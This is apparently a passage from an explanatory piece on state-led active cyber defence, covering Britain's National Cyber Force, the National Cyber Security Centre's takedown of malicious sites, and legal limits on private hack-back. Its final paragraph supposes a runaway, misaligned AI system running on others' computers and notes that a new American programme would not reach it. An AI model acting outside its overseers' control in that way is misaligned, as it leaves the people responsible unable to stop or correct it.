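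Britain leaves offensive operations to the state. Its National Cyber Force, which brings together GCHQ, the armed forces and other agencies, disrupts hostile governments, terrorists and serious criminals. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), it promised that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated. It also said that it sometimes wants to keep targets from realising that a cyber operation caused their problems. Such an operation can disrupt attackers but cannot deter them, because they do not know that anyone has responded. Private companies that access an attacker's computer without authorisation commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

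The National Cyber Security Centre uses a milder form of active response. It finds malicious websites and asks their hosting companies to remove them, so it does not have to break into any systems. In a 2025 assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats, the centre predicted that attackers would exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner and that defenders would have to keep pace with AI. This prediction supports using AI to defend networks, but it is not a policy of sending autonomous agents after attackers.

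The new American programme would be of little use against a runaway AI, because it covers foreign groups that commit crimes and a misaligned system acting alone is not a group. OpenAI's agents would have fallen outside it for another reason too, since they came from an American company. To stop such a system, the authorities would first have to send a request or a court order to whoever owns the computers it runs on.
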